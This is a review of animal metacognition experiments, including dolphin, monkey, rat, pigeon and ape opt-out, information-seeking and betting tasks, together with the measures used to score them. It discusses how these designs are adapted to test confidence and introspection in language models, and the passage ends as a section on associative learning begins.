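# Animal Metacognition Tests as Templates for Testing Introspection in Language Models

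## How can metacognition be tested without asking the subject?

Metacognition is monitoring one's own knowledge or thinking and using the result to guide behaviour. A student who skips an exam question because they can't recall the answer, and returns to it later, is doing both. The psychologist John Flavell introduced the word in the 1970s. Researchers have mostly studied metacognition in people by asking them how sure they are of an answer, or whether they would recognise it if they saw it.

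Animals cannot say what they know, so from the mid-1990s comparative psychologists (who study how mental abilities differ across species) built tests in which a subject shows what it knows through its behavior. It may turn down a hard trial, look for missing information, or bet on an answer it has just given. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, suggest that turning down a memory test may be functionally equivalent to a person saying "I do not know". Some researchers now give tests of this kind to language models, which are text-producing programs trained on very large amounts of human writing.

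Researchers disagree about what passing such a test shows. A subject might pass by introspection, meaning access to its own internal states that doesn't depend on cues available to an observer. It might also pass because it has learned that faint tones or long questions usually lead to bad outcomes.

### Monitoring and control

The standard framework comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognition into two levels in *Metamemory*. The object-level does the ordinary work, such as learning a list or retrieving a name, and the meta-level holds a model of what the object-level is doing. Monitoring passes information up to update that model, and control passes information down to start, continue or stop an object-level process. The object-level has no model of the meta-level.

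Someone memorising vocabulary repeats this loop many times in an evening. She judges how well she knows a word, compares that with how well she will need to know it, and either keeps studying or moves on. These judgments can be inaccurate. In one of Nelson's experiments, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything, but they later recalled only 49%.

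Monitoring and control are logically separate, so a system could have one without the other. Nelson and Narens give the example of a spy, who has information about a system but no influence over it. They studied monitoring mainly through subjective reports, which they treated as data to be explained, much as a student of optics might examine a telescope for its distortions. The separation matters a good deal when the subject cannot be questioned, because the experimenter then sees only control, such as skipping, searching or betting, and has to infer monitoring from it.

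### Hampton's four criteria

Robert Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, turned this inference into a checklist. A laboratory demonstration of metacognition needs:

1. A primary behaviour that the experimenter can observe and score for accuracy or efficiency. This is the primary task: a discrimination, a memory test or a set of questions.
2. Variation in that score. A subject that is always right gives its choices nothing to track.
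3. A secondary behaviour, also observable, from which the experimenter can infer monitoring or control. The commonest is the opt-out response, a choice that skips the current trial.
4. An explicit check that the two behaviours correlate. Were the questions that the subject skipped really the ones it could not answer?

The check works best when the experimenter has manipulated what the subject knows and so doesn't have to guess. For example, a teacher could leave a topic out of the course, put it on the exam, and see whether students skip the questions about it.

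None of the criteria involves language or consciousness, so a researcher can apply them to a rat as easily as to a student. They are fairly easy to meet, though. Hampton counts several species as clearly meeting them, and stresses that this does not establish which mechanism produced the correlation.

### Public and private mechanisms

Hampton uses two everyday cases to separate the possible mechanisms. In the first, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You search your memory and see whether the title comes to mind. The result is a private signal, an internal state that only you can use directly.

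Now suppose a friend asks whether you could answer a question that his six-year-old has about psychology. He hasn't told you the question, so you can't try to recall the answer. If you are a psychologist, you will say yes, and probably be right, because you have the training and expect a six-year-old's question to be easy. Your training and the child's age are public cues, signs of difficulty that an outside observer could use as well as you. Your friend could therefore predict your success about as accurately as you could, but he would be much worse at guessing whether you remember the Skinner title.

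One test compares a subject's predictions about itself with an outsider's predictions about it. Psychologists had run versions of this test on people well before Hampton wrote. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, gave 168 students general-information questions. Each student ranked the questions they had failed to answer by how likely they were to recognise the answer, and was later tested on the same questions. The students' own rankings had a mean correlation of 0.28 with their later performance, compared with 0.12 for rankings based on other people's average feeling of knowing. Rankings by difficulty, measured as the share of other people who had recalled each answer, had a mean correlation of 0.38.

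The students had some information about themselves that other people's feelings did not capture, but an outsider with a table of question difficulty would still have predicted their performance better than they did. This is a problem for any test based on opting out, because a subject that declines the right trials may be consulting its memory or may be using something like the table.

In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) had an observer watch someone try to answer questions and then predict which of the missed answers that person would recognise. The 106 people being observed predicted their own performance better than the observers did, and the observers did better than judges who knew almost nothing about those people. Both sets of predictions were related to observable features, such as how long a person took before giving up and how plausible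 the wrong answers were. Some of what feels like introspection may therefore be inference from one's own observable behaviour. The remaining advantage is consistent with privileged access, which means knowing one's own states better than an outsider with the same inputs and comparable resources. It could also come from people knowing their own history, such as which courses they took at school, when the observer does not.

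Hampton argues that researchers can infer a private mechanism in animals only by ruling out the likely public ones. Most of the controls in the animal literature are meant to do this.

### Scoring an opt-out test

Suppose a subject faces 100 open questions, such as ones asking for names or dates, and would get 60 right if it had to answer them all. It may decline any question, and it declines 30 of the 40 it would miss and 10 of the 60 it would get right.

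| | Would be right | Would be wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Declines | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Share declined | 17% | 75% | 40% |

It now scores 50 out of 60, or 83%. Declining 40 questions at random would not produce this gain, because it would remove right and wrong answers in proportion and leave the score at about 60%.

An experimenter cannot fill in this table directly from the subject's behaviour, because a declined question has no answer to score. The usual remedy is to mix in forced trials, on which the subject cannot decline. If the subject gets 60% of the forced trials right, it should be able to answer about 60 of 100 comparable questions. It chose to answer 60 and got 50 right, so it could have answered about 10 of the 40 it declined.

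The two decline rates, 75% and 17%, differ by 58 percentage points. This gap is a simple measure of metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a subject's opt-outs, bets or confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A subject that declined at random would have a gap of zero.

A weakness of the gap is that it depends on how willing the subject is to decline. If errors were penalized much more heavily, the same subject might take only the 20 questions it feels surest about and get them all right. Its score would rise to 100%, but its gap would fall to 33 points, because it would now decline 40 of the 60 questions it could have answered correctly. Its self-knowledge need not have changed, since the same inner ranking of the questions, from surest to least sure, could produce both results with different cut-offs.

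*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) calls this willingness metacognitive bias and recommends measures that separate it from sensitivity. One is the type-2 AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off. "Type 2" means the judgment is about one's own answer, whereas a type-1 judgment is about the world. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

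For the subject in the table, taking a question counts as high confidence and declining it as low. The area under the ROC curve can then be computed from pairs of questions, one the subject would get right and one it would miss. In 62.5% of these pairs (50/60 times 30/40), it takes the first and declines the second. In another third, it takes both or declines both, and these pairs count half. The area is therefore 0.79. This estimate is coarse because a take-or-decline choice gives only one cut-off. Bets of several sizes or a rating scale give more.

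Sensitivity also differs from calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. A second model that reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong is somewhat overconfident on average, but its confidence is far more useful for that decision.

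Type-2 AUROC removes the influence of bias but not of skill at the primary task. Suppose a subject answers 100 two-option questions, knowing 20 of the answers and guessing the other 80. It gets about 60 right, the same as before. Even if it can always tell knowing from guessing, it cannot tell its 40 lucky guesses from its 40 unlucky ones, so its type-2 AUROC cannot exceed 0.67. The subject in the table reached 0.79 with imperfect self-knowledge because guesses at names or dates rarely succeed, so nearly all its right answers were ones it knew.

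Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is based on d′, the usual measure of how well a subject tells two kinds of stimulus apart. If the evidence for each kind forms a bell curve, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is estimated from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that a subject using all its evidence to judge its own answers would need for its ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the observed ratings do. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost in the confidence judgment.

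Correcting for task difficulty can reverse a comparison between models. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), three language models made two-way judgments about sentences and rated their confidence. Mistral-Medium-2508, judging whether sentences came from speech or writing, had a lower type-2 AUROC but a higher efficiency ratio than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative. The speech-or-writing task was harder for Mistral, which left it less evidence on which to base its confidence ratings.

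Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared the ratio with other measures and found none that clearly outperformed it. But the ratio requires a two-choice task. Cacioli first applied it to open factual questions and later withdrew those results, because without a two-way decision both meta-d′ and d′ are calculated from the same confidence and correctness data, which pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the subject does. Cacioli instead uses the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence signal removes, which is about 26% for the subject in the table.

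### Why the method attracts researchers who study language models

Animals can't describe their own mental states, and language models do it so readily that their descriptions are hard to trust. Models learn from human writing, including people's accounts of their doubts and memory lapses, and can produce similar accounts fluently. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that this makes them almost uniquely unsuited to giving trustworthy self-reports, since an answer that sounds introspective may only reproduce patterns from those texts. A model can even describe itself accurately without introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer (the standard design for such models) simply because its developers trained it to. An opt-out test lets researchers set aside what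 a model says about itself and study its choices instead. Ackerman lets models hand a question to a teammate, and checks whether they hand over the ones they would get wrong. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also cite animal experiments as their inspiration, and let models abstain from multiple-choice questions that they have already answered once without that option. Training also shapes the choice to abstain, however, and a model could have learned from text which questions people find hard. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, consider it unsettled whether models have metacognition or imitate it.

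## What do animals do when they may decline a hard trial?

The opt-out design that Ackerman and Kumaran's group took from animal research began with an experiment on a single dolphin, which the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues published in 1995. Researchers later gave versions of the test to monkeys, rats and pigeons. The versions differ mainly in what the animal gets for declining and in whether it must decide before or after it sees the test, and both details affect how much researchers can conclude from a result.

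### The dolphin and the third paddle

In its primary task, the dolphin had to press a left paddle after a 2100 Hz tone and a right paddle after any lower tone, down to 1200 Hz. The 1200 Hz tone is almost ten semitones below 2100 Hz, which is easy to hear. The hardest tone, at 2099 Hz, is less than a hundredth of a semitone below it. As the lower tones approached 2100 Hz, the dolphin made more errors, typically pressing the left paddle as if it had heard 2100 Hz.

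Once the dolphin had learned the discrimination, the experimenters added a third paddle, which cancelled the current trial and replaced it with a 1200 Hz tone. This replacement trial was as easy as possible, but escaping delayed the reward because the dolphin had to hear and answer another tone. As Hampton explains, the dolphin could earn rewards fastest by answering the easy tones and escaping the hard ones.

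The dolphin's behaviour generally fitted this rule. It seldom pressed the third paddle after low tones and pressed it more often as the tones neared 2100 Hz. Near that point it also showed what Smith's group called "ancillary behaviors", which Hampton describes as vacillating between responses. Smith's group gave human listeners a similar escape option. The listeners used it sparingly, on the hardest trials near their threshold, where they could not reliably tell the tones apart. The dolphin's pattern was nearly identical to theirs.

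The evidence came from comparing two curves, one showing how accurate the subject is at each pitch and the other showing how often it escapes at that pitch. If escapes are most common where accuracy is lowest, the subject is avoiding trials that it is likely to fail. The human curves served as a comparison for the dolphin's, since people in the same position can be uncertain and know it. However, the study tested only one dolphin, and all its hard tones lay in one narrow band of pitch, which the dolphin could have learned to avoid.

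### Monkeys and people on the same tasks

In 1997 Smith's group published two studies in which rhesus monkeys and people did the same tasks. In one, the subject looked at a box of lit pixels on a screen and judged whether it was dense or sparse. Boxes close to the boundary between dense and sparse were hard to classify, as tones close to 2100 Hz had been for the dolphin. A third response let the subject skip the trial.

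The other study used a same-different task, in which the subject compared two stimuli and judged whether they matched. The experimenters shrank the differences until many "different" pairs were hard to tell from "same" pairs. They also used several stimulus levels at once, so any one level could appear in an easy pair or a hard one. A monkey therefore had to compare the two stimuli to tell whether a trial was hard.

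Monkeys and people produced similar curves. Both skipped most often around the threshold and rarely on easy trials. Smith, Shields and Washburn (2003) reviewed the human, monkey and dolphin results in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, and described animals' and humans' performances as nearly identical. The people also reported that the look of the box prompted their "dense" and "sparse" responses, but that a feeling of doubt prompted them to skip.

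Smith's group saw this likeness as a reason to credit the animals with a similar kind of decision. This argument by analogy depends on similar curves having similar causes. But a curve that peaks near the threshold is fairly simple, and more than one process could produce it.

Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) say in *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* that their monkey experiments offered the uncertainty response on every trial, so those experiments also lacked forced trials. Suppose a monkey answers half of the boxes nearest the boundary and gets 60% of them right. If it would also have got 60% of the skipped boxes right, it has noticed only that boxes of this density are hard. If it would have got only 50% right, it has also distinguished, to some degree, the boxes it could judge from those it couldn't. Without forced trials, the experimenter cannot tell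 which is the case.

A 1998 experiment by the same group tested memory instead of perception. On each trial a monkey saw a list of four random polygons, one after another. A single polygon then appeared, and the monkey had to indicate whether it had been in the list. People and animals usually remember the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, and the monkeys did too. When the experimenters let the monkeys decline tests, they did so more often for the middle items than for the first and last.

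This design is useful because nothing on the screen marked a polygon as hard. The experimenters assigned 101 polygons to the four positions at random, so no shape was consistently a middle item, and the test polygon appeared alone with no sign of its position in the list. Hampton concludes that visible features of the test are unlikely to have guided the monkeys' choices.

Both monkeys, Abel and Baker, declined most often when the test polygon had not been in the list. This made sense for Abel, who was relatively poor at those trials. But Baker was quite accurate on them, so he was declining tests he would usually have passed.

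Beran and colleagues later turned the monkey task into a game for children aged about four and a half. The child saw a gift in one of 20 shades between blue and pink and gave it to one of two cartoon mice, depending on its colour. A child who was unsure could hand the gift to a helper, who passed it to the right mouse. The children received a sticker after every five gifts no matter what they had done with them, so the stickers did not reward asking for help.

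The 17 children in the analysis asked for help most often in the middle of the range, where they also made the most mistakes. Across the 20 shades, the share of correct answers and the share of requests for help had a correlation of −0.49. The children asked for help over roughly the middle third of the colours, which is less precise than adults and monkeys usually are on such tasks. One child asked for help only once and another never did.

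### Choosing before the test appears

In all of these tasks, the decline option appeared alongside the possible answers, so an animal with no ready answer might have pressed the decline button only because no other response came first. Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment made two rhesus monkeys decide whether to take the test before they saw it. According to Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, the field came to regard this design as the gold standard for documenting metacognition in animals.

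The primary task was delayed matching to sample, a standard test of memory. A monkey saw a clip-art image on a touch-sensitive screen. The image disappeared, and after a delay the monkey had to pick it out from among others. Hampton gradually lengthened the delay until the monkeys scored between chance and perfect, so that they would remember the image on some trials and forget it on others. The monkeys saw new images every day.

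After the delay, but before the test images appeared, the screen let the monkey take the memory test or decline it. A monkey that took the test received a favoured food for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. Declining always brought a less desirable food. On forced trials, the screen offered only the option to take the test.

The lesser reward gives the monkey a reason to decline some tests but not all. If it values the lesser food half as much as the favoured one, it does best to take the test whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A monkey with a stronger preference for the favoured food should take more risks. How often a monkey declines therefore depends partly on its metacognitive bias, so the evidence of metacognition comes from which tests it declines.

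Hampton reasoned that a monkey able to tell whether it remembers should be more accurate on tests it has chosen to take than on forced ones, and should decline more often when the experimenter has weakened its memory. One of the two monkeys met both criteria under every condition, and the other met them in all but one.

The monkeys were more accurate on tests they accepted than on tests they had to take. Hampton then weakened their memory in two ways. On some trials he left out the sample, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they overwhelmingly declined the test. On others he varied the delay, and they declined more often after longer delays.

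Crystal reproduces one monkey's results at each delay. Its accuracy advantage on chosen tests over forced ones grew as the delay lengthened, as it should for a monkey that monitors its memory. Suppose each test shows four images, and the monkey always knows whether it remembers the sample and declines the test whenever it has forgotten. After a short delay it remembers 90% of the samples. On forced tests it guesses on the other 10% and gets a quarter of those right, scoring 92.5%. On chosen tests it scores 100%. After a long delay it remembers only 40%, so its forced score drops to 55% while its chosen score stays at 100%. The gap grows from 7.5 points to 45. Real monkeys are less exact, but the gap should widen in the same way.

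A monkey that had learned only that long waits lead to failure would decline many tests after a long delay, but it would have no basis for choosing which ones. Its accuracy at that delay would therefore be the same on chosen and forced trials. If accuracy at a fixed delay is higher on chosen trials, the monkey's choices must have depended on something that varied from trial to trial. The strength of its memory for the sample is an obvious candidate, although not the only one.

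The no-sample trials had an ordinary delay and choice screen, and differed from normal trials only in that no image came first. The monkeys' choice to decline them fits the idea that they checked for a memory and found none. But an outside observer could also have noticed that the image was missing, so these trials alone are weaker evidence of a memory check than they may seem.

Other laboratories have since tested rhesus monkeys on similar tasks. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) reports that the monkeys again tended to decline after longer intervals or when they had received no sample. It finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories.

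### Rats judging the length of a noise

In a 2007 experiment, Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted Hampton's design for rats. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (up to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 seconds or more). The shortest and longest noises were easy to classify, since 8 seconds is four times as long as 2. The two middle noises, at 3.62 and 4.42 seconds, were hard because one is only about a fifth longer than the other.

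After the noise, two openings in the wall lit up. If the rat poked its nose into one, two levers came out, one for "short" and one for "long". If it chose the other, it skipped the test. On forced trials, only the opening that led to the test lit up. The correct lever earned the rat six food pellets, the wrong one earned nothing, and skipping earned three.

With these payoffs, a rat that guessed between the two levers would be right half the time and earn three pellets on average, the same as it would earn by declining. A rat that could do even slightly better than guess would earn more on average by taking the test, so it would have no reason to decline if it wanted only as many pellets as possible. Declining did offer a certain reward instead of a gamble, and perhaps a little less work.

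The rats still declined some tests, and did so more often as the noise got closer to the middle of the range. Their accuracy also fell as the noise got harder to classify, and it fell further on forced tests than on tests they had chosen to take. Foote and Crystal took these two patterns together as evidence that a non-primate knows its own cognitive state. Crystal gives results for three rats individually as well as their average.

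The experiment kept Hampton's order of choice and test, but the comparison is weaker because the rats heard noises from the same fixed range throughout, whereas Hampton's monkeys had to recall images that changed every day. The rats had also heard the whole noise before they chose, so a rat could simply have learned to decline after any noise of about four seconds. Foote and Crystal had planned to test whether the rats would use the decline response correctly with new stimuli, but Crystal later doubted that even the original patterns required metacognition, after other researchers reproduced them with a simple model that had none.

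### The pigeons

Pigeons have mostly failed tests of this kind. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, note that researchers had credited rhesus monkeys, dolphins and rats with metacognition, but apparently not pigeons. The researchers had used two criteria, that an animal declines hard trials more often and that it scores better on trials it chose to take than on trials it was forced to take.

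Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth (1999), at the University of Toronto, made the first attempt, offering pigeons the chance to decline a memory test. In one experiment the option appeared with the test, and they also tried making the birds choose beforehand, as Hampton's monkeys later did. Crystal describes the 1999 paper as suggesting that pigeons may show signs of metacognition, but Sutton and Shettleworth (2008) tested pigeons again and got results that put this in doubt. Hampton points out that neither paper reported metacognitive performance when the pigeons had to choose before seeing the test.

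Sole, Shettleworth and Bennett (2003) had pigeons classify displays as sparse or dense, much as Smith's monkeys had done, and added a third option that always gave a medium amount of food. The pigeons chose it most often for the displays that were hardest to classify, but otherwise they did not behave like the monkeys. A peak in declining near the boundary is thus easier to obtain than the other signs of metacognition, so the dolphin's curve is weaker evidence than the combination of signs that Hampton looked for.

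Crystal rejects using the pigeons' failure as evidence that the monkeys needed more than reward learning to pass. The argument is that pigeons are good at learning which response is rewarded in which situation, so they should have passed if that were enough. But a species that fails one procedure may succeed with another, and new methods have sometimes overturned long-held conclusions.

The early pigeon experiments were also small. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* (2023) notes that they used only three birds each, and that later studies with different tasks or situations found positive evidence in pigeons.

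## Do animals look for information, or bet, according to what they know?

An animal that presses a decline button skips the trial. A person who is unsure often looks up the answer instead, or answers anyway and says how sure they are. Comparative psychologists have based tests on both behaviors. In an information-seeking test, the subject can look, review or ask for a hint before it answers. In a betting test, it bets food or tokens on an answer, often one it has just given.

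### The tubes task

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced the standard information-seeking test in 2001, with three chimpanzees and three orangutans. An experimenter laid two opaque tubes on a platform just out of the ape's reach and put a piece of orange in one of them. On some trials the ape watched, and on others a cardboard screen blocked its view while he put his hand into both tubes so that his movements would not reveal the location. He then pushed the platform up to the cage, and the ape could touch one tube and receive whatever was inside. The ends of the tubes faced the cage, so the ape could bend down and look inside before choosing, though nobody had trained it to do so.

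When the apes had seen where the reward went, they chose correctly every time. When they hadn't, they looked into the tubes more often. They were right on 83% of these trials if they looked first and on 45% if they didn't, about what they would get by guessing between two tubes. Eleven chimpanzees then showed the same tendency with three tubes, although three of them never looked. Children aged about two and a half also looked more when they hadn't seen where the reward went. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, bonobos and gorillas do the same.

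In a test with hard tones or dots, the experimenter has to estimate from average accuracy how likely the animal is not to know the answer on a given trial. In the tubes task, the experimenter decides whether the animal sees the food go in. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) points out other advantages. The animals need little training and do fewer test trials, so they have fewer chances to learn which cues go with which outcomes. The tubes also look alike, so their appearance gives no hint about where the food is.

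The screen, however, is a public cue. An onlooker could predict from the screen alone when the ape should look, and the ape might have learned that looking leads to food after a screen has appeared. It might also have a general habit of looking around until it sees food and then taking it, which requires no sense of its own ignorance.

Some of the apes' behaviour doesn't fit this habit of searching until they see food. In a later experiment Call shook the tubes so that the food rattled, and the apes that could locate food by sound looked less, although they still hadn't seen any. In the original two-tube experiment, an ape that found the first tube empty took the other without checking it on 27% of trials. This kind of inference was rarer with three tubes. Chimpanzees that had found two tubes empty took the third unchecked on only 14% of trials, and only two of the eight chimpanzees in that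 situation ever did so.

In 2004, Hampton, Zivin and Murray gave rhesus monkeys a version with four tubes. The monkeys checked the tubes when they had not seen where the food was put, and chose at once when they had. These were laboratory animals doing repeated trials, so they had some chance to learn during the experiment. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* removed that chance by giving 120 monkeys one trial each. Monkeys whose view had been blocked tended to peer into a central spot from which they could check both hiding places. They could still have drawn on a lifetime of searching for food.

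### Raising the price of a look

Apes and monkeys sometimes look into the tubes even when they have watched the food being hidden. Call compared this to a traveller who knows the passport is in the bag but checks again, because checking takes little effort and losing the passport would be serious. If needless looks are precautions like this, an animal that knows where the food is should stop looking when it takes more effort, while one that doesn't know should keep looking. An animal that has only learned to look after a certain cue has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

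Researchers can vary the reward to test for response competition, in which an animal looks only because no tube is attracting its hand. If so, a better reward should draw the animal more strongly to a tube it has seen baited, and so reduce needless looks.

Great apes passed both checks. When looking took more effort, they made far fewer needless looks but still looked at a high rate when they had to. When the reward was better, they made more needless looks, the opposite of what response competition predicts. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* cautions that apes may simply enjoy the sight of good food.

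The evidence from macaques is less clear. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, tested ten free-ranging monkeys with four tubes. They changed the height of the tubes, because a monkey has to stoop further to look into low ones. On obvious trials the experimenter put her fingers only into the baited tube, and on ambiguous trials she put them into all four. With an ordinary reward, the monkeys looked on the following shares of trials:

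| | Looking was easy | Looking was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious baiting (no need to look) | 56% | 29% |
| Ambiguous baiting (need to look) | 92% | 73% |

As a group, the monkeys cut needless looks by about half and useful ones by about a fifth. Only five of the ten cut only needless looks, and the drop was statistically significant in three of those five. Replacing sweet potato or carrot with a peanut made no reliable difference to the group. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* says that both apes and macaques reduced only unnecessary looking, but these figures support that for only some of the macaques.

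When the monkeys looked unnecessarily on obvious trials, their first look went into the baited tube 95% of the time, compared with 26% on ambiguous trials, which is about chance with four tubes. They had remembered where the food was and were checking that tube.

Capuchin monkeys did worse. When experimenters lowered the tray to make looking harder, capuchins looked less whether or not they had seen the baiting. Paukner and colleagues found that they also looked into transparent tubes, when they could already see the contents, and into bent opaque tubes, where looking gave them no information. A habit of looking into tubes would explain this better than the monkeys checking what they know. In a study by Basile and colleagues, only one of five capuchins at first looked reliably more often after hidden baiting, and most did so only after training.

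### Searching for names, tools and lids

In all of these tests the animal was looking for food, which hungry animals do anyway. In 2013 Michael Beran and two colleagues tried to avoid this problem with three chimpanzees that had learned to name foods. To get a hidden food, a chimpanzee had to name it, either immediately or after going to check the container. In both experiments in *Language-Trained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Name What They Have Seen*, the chimpanzees were significantly more likely to check the container first when they could not know what was in it.

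In this test, a chimpanzee names the food from a distance. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* (2018) points out that a pull towards visible food therefore can't explain the choice between naming and checking. The reward was still the food in the container, though, so the chimpanzees may have had a habit of finding the food first. Bohn and colleagues (2017) tested for that habit by hiding tools instead of food. Their chimpanzees and orangutans had to pick a tool to reach food that was in plain view, and they peeked over a barrier at the tools more often when they had not seen them beforehand.

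Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, ran a similar test with capuchins, which had to find a cup that contained food and had no lid. A monkey could stand up to see which cups had lids, or crouch to see through a clear stand which cups held food. The useful look was from above in trials where every cup held food and only some had lids, and from below in trials where every cup was open and only some held food.

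The 16 capuchins peeked more when small screens hid the cups, and a search for food alone doesn't easily explain this. But they did not match their peeks to what they were missing. The arrangement of lids and food had no reliable effect on whether they looked from above or below, and monkeys that made the useful peek did not choose significantly better than those that didn't. With four cups to choose from, they were right on 36% of these trials, compared with 68% when they could see everything.

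Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect a gap in their knowledge without knowing what would fill it. But the capuchins could have peeked because they saw a small screen to peek over, rather than because they detected a gap in their knowledge, though the single session with screens left little time to learn that response during the test.

### Hints and bets

Monkeys also seek information in computer tasks. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) found that monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. The researchers concluded that monkeys seek new knowledge when they need it. Asking for a hint is further from foraging than bending down to look for food. But the monkeys may have learned to ask whenever a problem was unfamiliar, and an observer could identify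 the unfamiliar problems by counting trials.

The same researchers had monkeys bet on their memory. A monkey saw a series of pictures one at a time, and then nine pictures together, one of which had been in the series. It touched the picture it thought it had seen and then, before learning whether it was right, chose between two icons. If it chose the high-risk icon, it gained three tokens for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one. If it chose the low-risk icon, it always gained one. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food.

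If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a high-risk bet on it is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average. This is more than the one token guaranteed by a low-risk bet only when *p* is above two-thirds. A monkey that has forgotten the pictures and guesses among nine would lose more than two tokens on average by betting high, so it has a strong reason to bet low. The monkeys chose the high-risk icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

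Betting after the answer avoids two problems that arise when a decline button appears alongside the answers. The monkey has already responded, so it can't be choosing the low-bet icon only because no answer came to mind. Every trial also has a scored answer, so researchers can compare each bet with its answer without relying on forced trials.

It is harder to establish what the bet is based on. A monkey that has just answered may bet according to how long it hesitated, which an observer could also time. Monkeys also need a lot of training to use the icons, which gives them time to learn which cues go with which payoffs. Ferrigno and colleagues (2017) found that rhesus monkeys bet more on their memory for high-contrast pictures, although they remembered these no better than low-contrast ones. Bets can therefore depend partly on how easy a picture was to see.

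### Walking to the food dispenser

Beran's group also looked for a sign of confidence that needed little training. Chimpanzees did a memory test on a computer that delivered food for right answers at a different spot. A chimpanzee lost the food if it wasn't there when the food arrived, so it had to decide whether to set off before getting any feedback. The chimpanzees set off more often after right answers than after wrong ones. Children aged three to five did the same in a similar experiment, and capuchins did so less precisely and flexibly than the chimpanzees.

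Like the betting icons, this test comes after the answer, so every trial is scored. The animal doesn't have to learn what each icon's payoff is, but the experimenter can't easily vary what the animal stands to gain or lose by walking. A chimpanzee might also set off after any answer it gave quickly, if quick answers had usually been right.

### Monkeys that always made the same bet

Monkeys don't always bet sensibly. In *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, Beran and Friedlein (2025) trained 17 capuchins and five rhesus monkeys to remember a picture for ten seconds and then find it among four. Before the memory test, the monkey chose a high or low wager. With a high wager, a right answer earned four pellets and a wrong one led to a 30-second wait. With a low wager, a right answer earned two pellets and a wrong one led to a 10-second wait. On half of the trials,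 the monkey was offered only one wager, so that it kept experiencing the consequences of both.

By the last phase, 15 monkeys remained, and the researchers had added red pointed shapes that were much harder to tell apart than the usual clip art. Accuracy was 76% for clip art and 28% for the shapes, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The monkeys' wagers didn't reflect this difference. Twelve monkeys, including all five rhesus monkeys, bet high on at least 90% of trials, and two capuchins bet low about as consistently. The remaining capuchin, Nala, varied her bets according to when the wager appeared. She nearly always bet high when it came after the ten-second delay, and less than half the time when it came before. Accuracy doesn't obviously explain this, since the monkeys as a group did about equally well in both cases.

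The payoffs gave the monkeys much less reason to discriminate than the tokens had. A high wager doubled the reward for a right answer, and the only penalty for a wrong answer was lost time, so always betting high earned the most pellets per trial. Even counting the waits, a monkey that switched to low wagers for the shapes would have earned at most about 15% more pellets per minute. This estimate uses the accuracies above, with shapes on about 30% of the trials and each trial lasting at least 11 seconds.

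Beran and Friedlein acknowledge that the difference between two and four pellets may have been more noticeable to the monkeys than anything else in the task, but they prefer the explanation that choosing a wager while holding a picture in memory was too demanding. Monkeys in the same laboratory had used a similar set of wagers successfully in 2005, so the payoffs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Beran and Friedlein also say that, in their experience, getting monkeys to bet on their performance is much harder than getting other kinds of metacognitive response.

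## Could the animals have learned these responses by association?

Most of the animals in these experiments learned to opt out or bet over many trials, nearly all of which ended in food, nothing or a timeout (an enforced wait before the next trial). Critics argue that this training alone could explain the results. In associative learning, an animal learns through reward and punishment which response to each cue brings a reward, and it needs no knowledge of its own mind to learn this.

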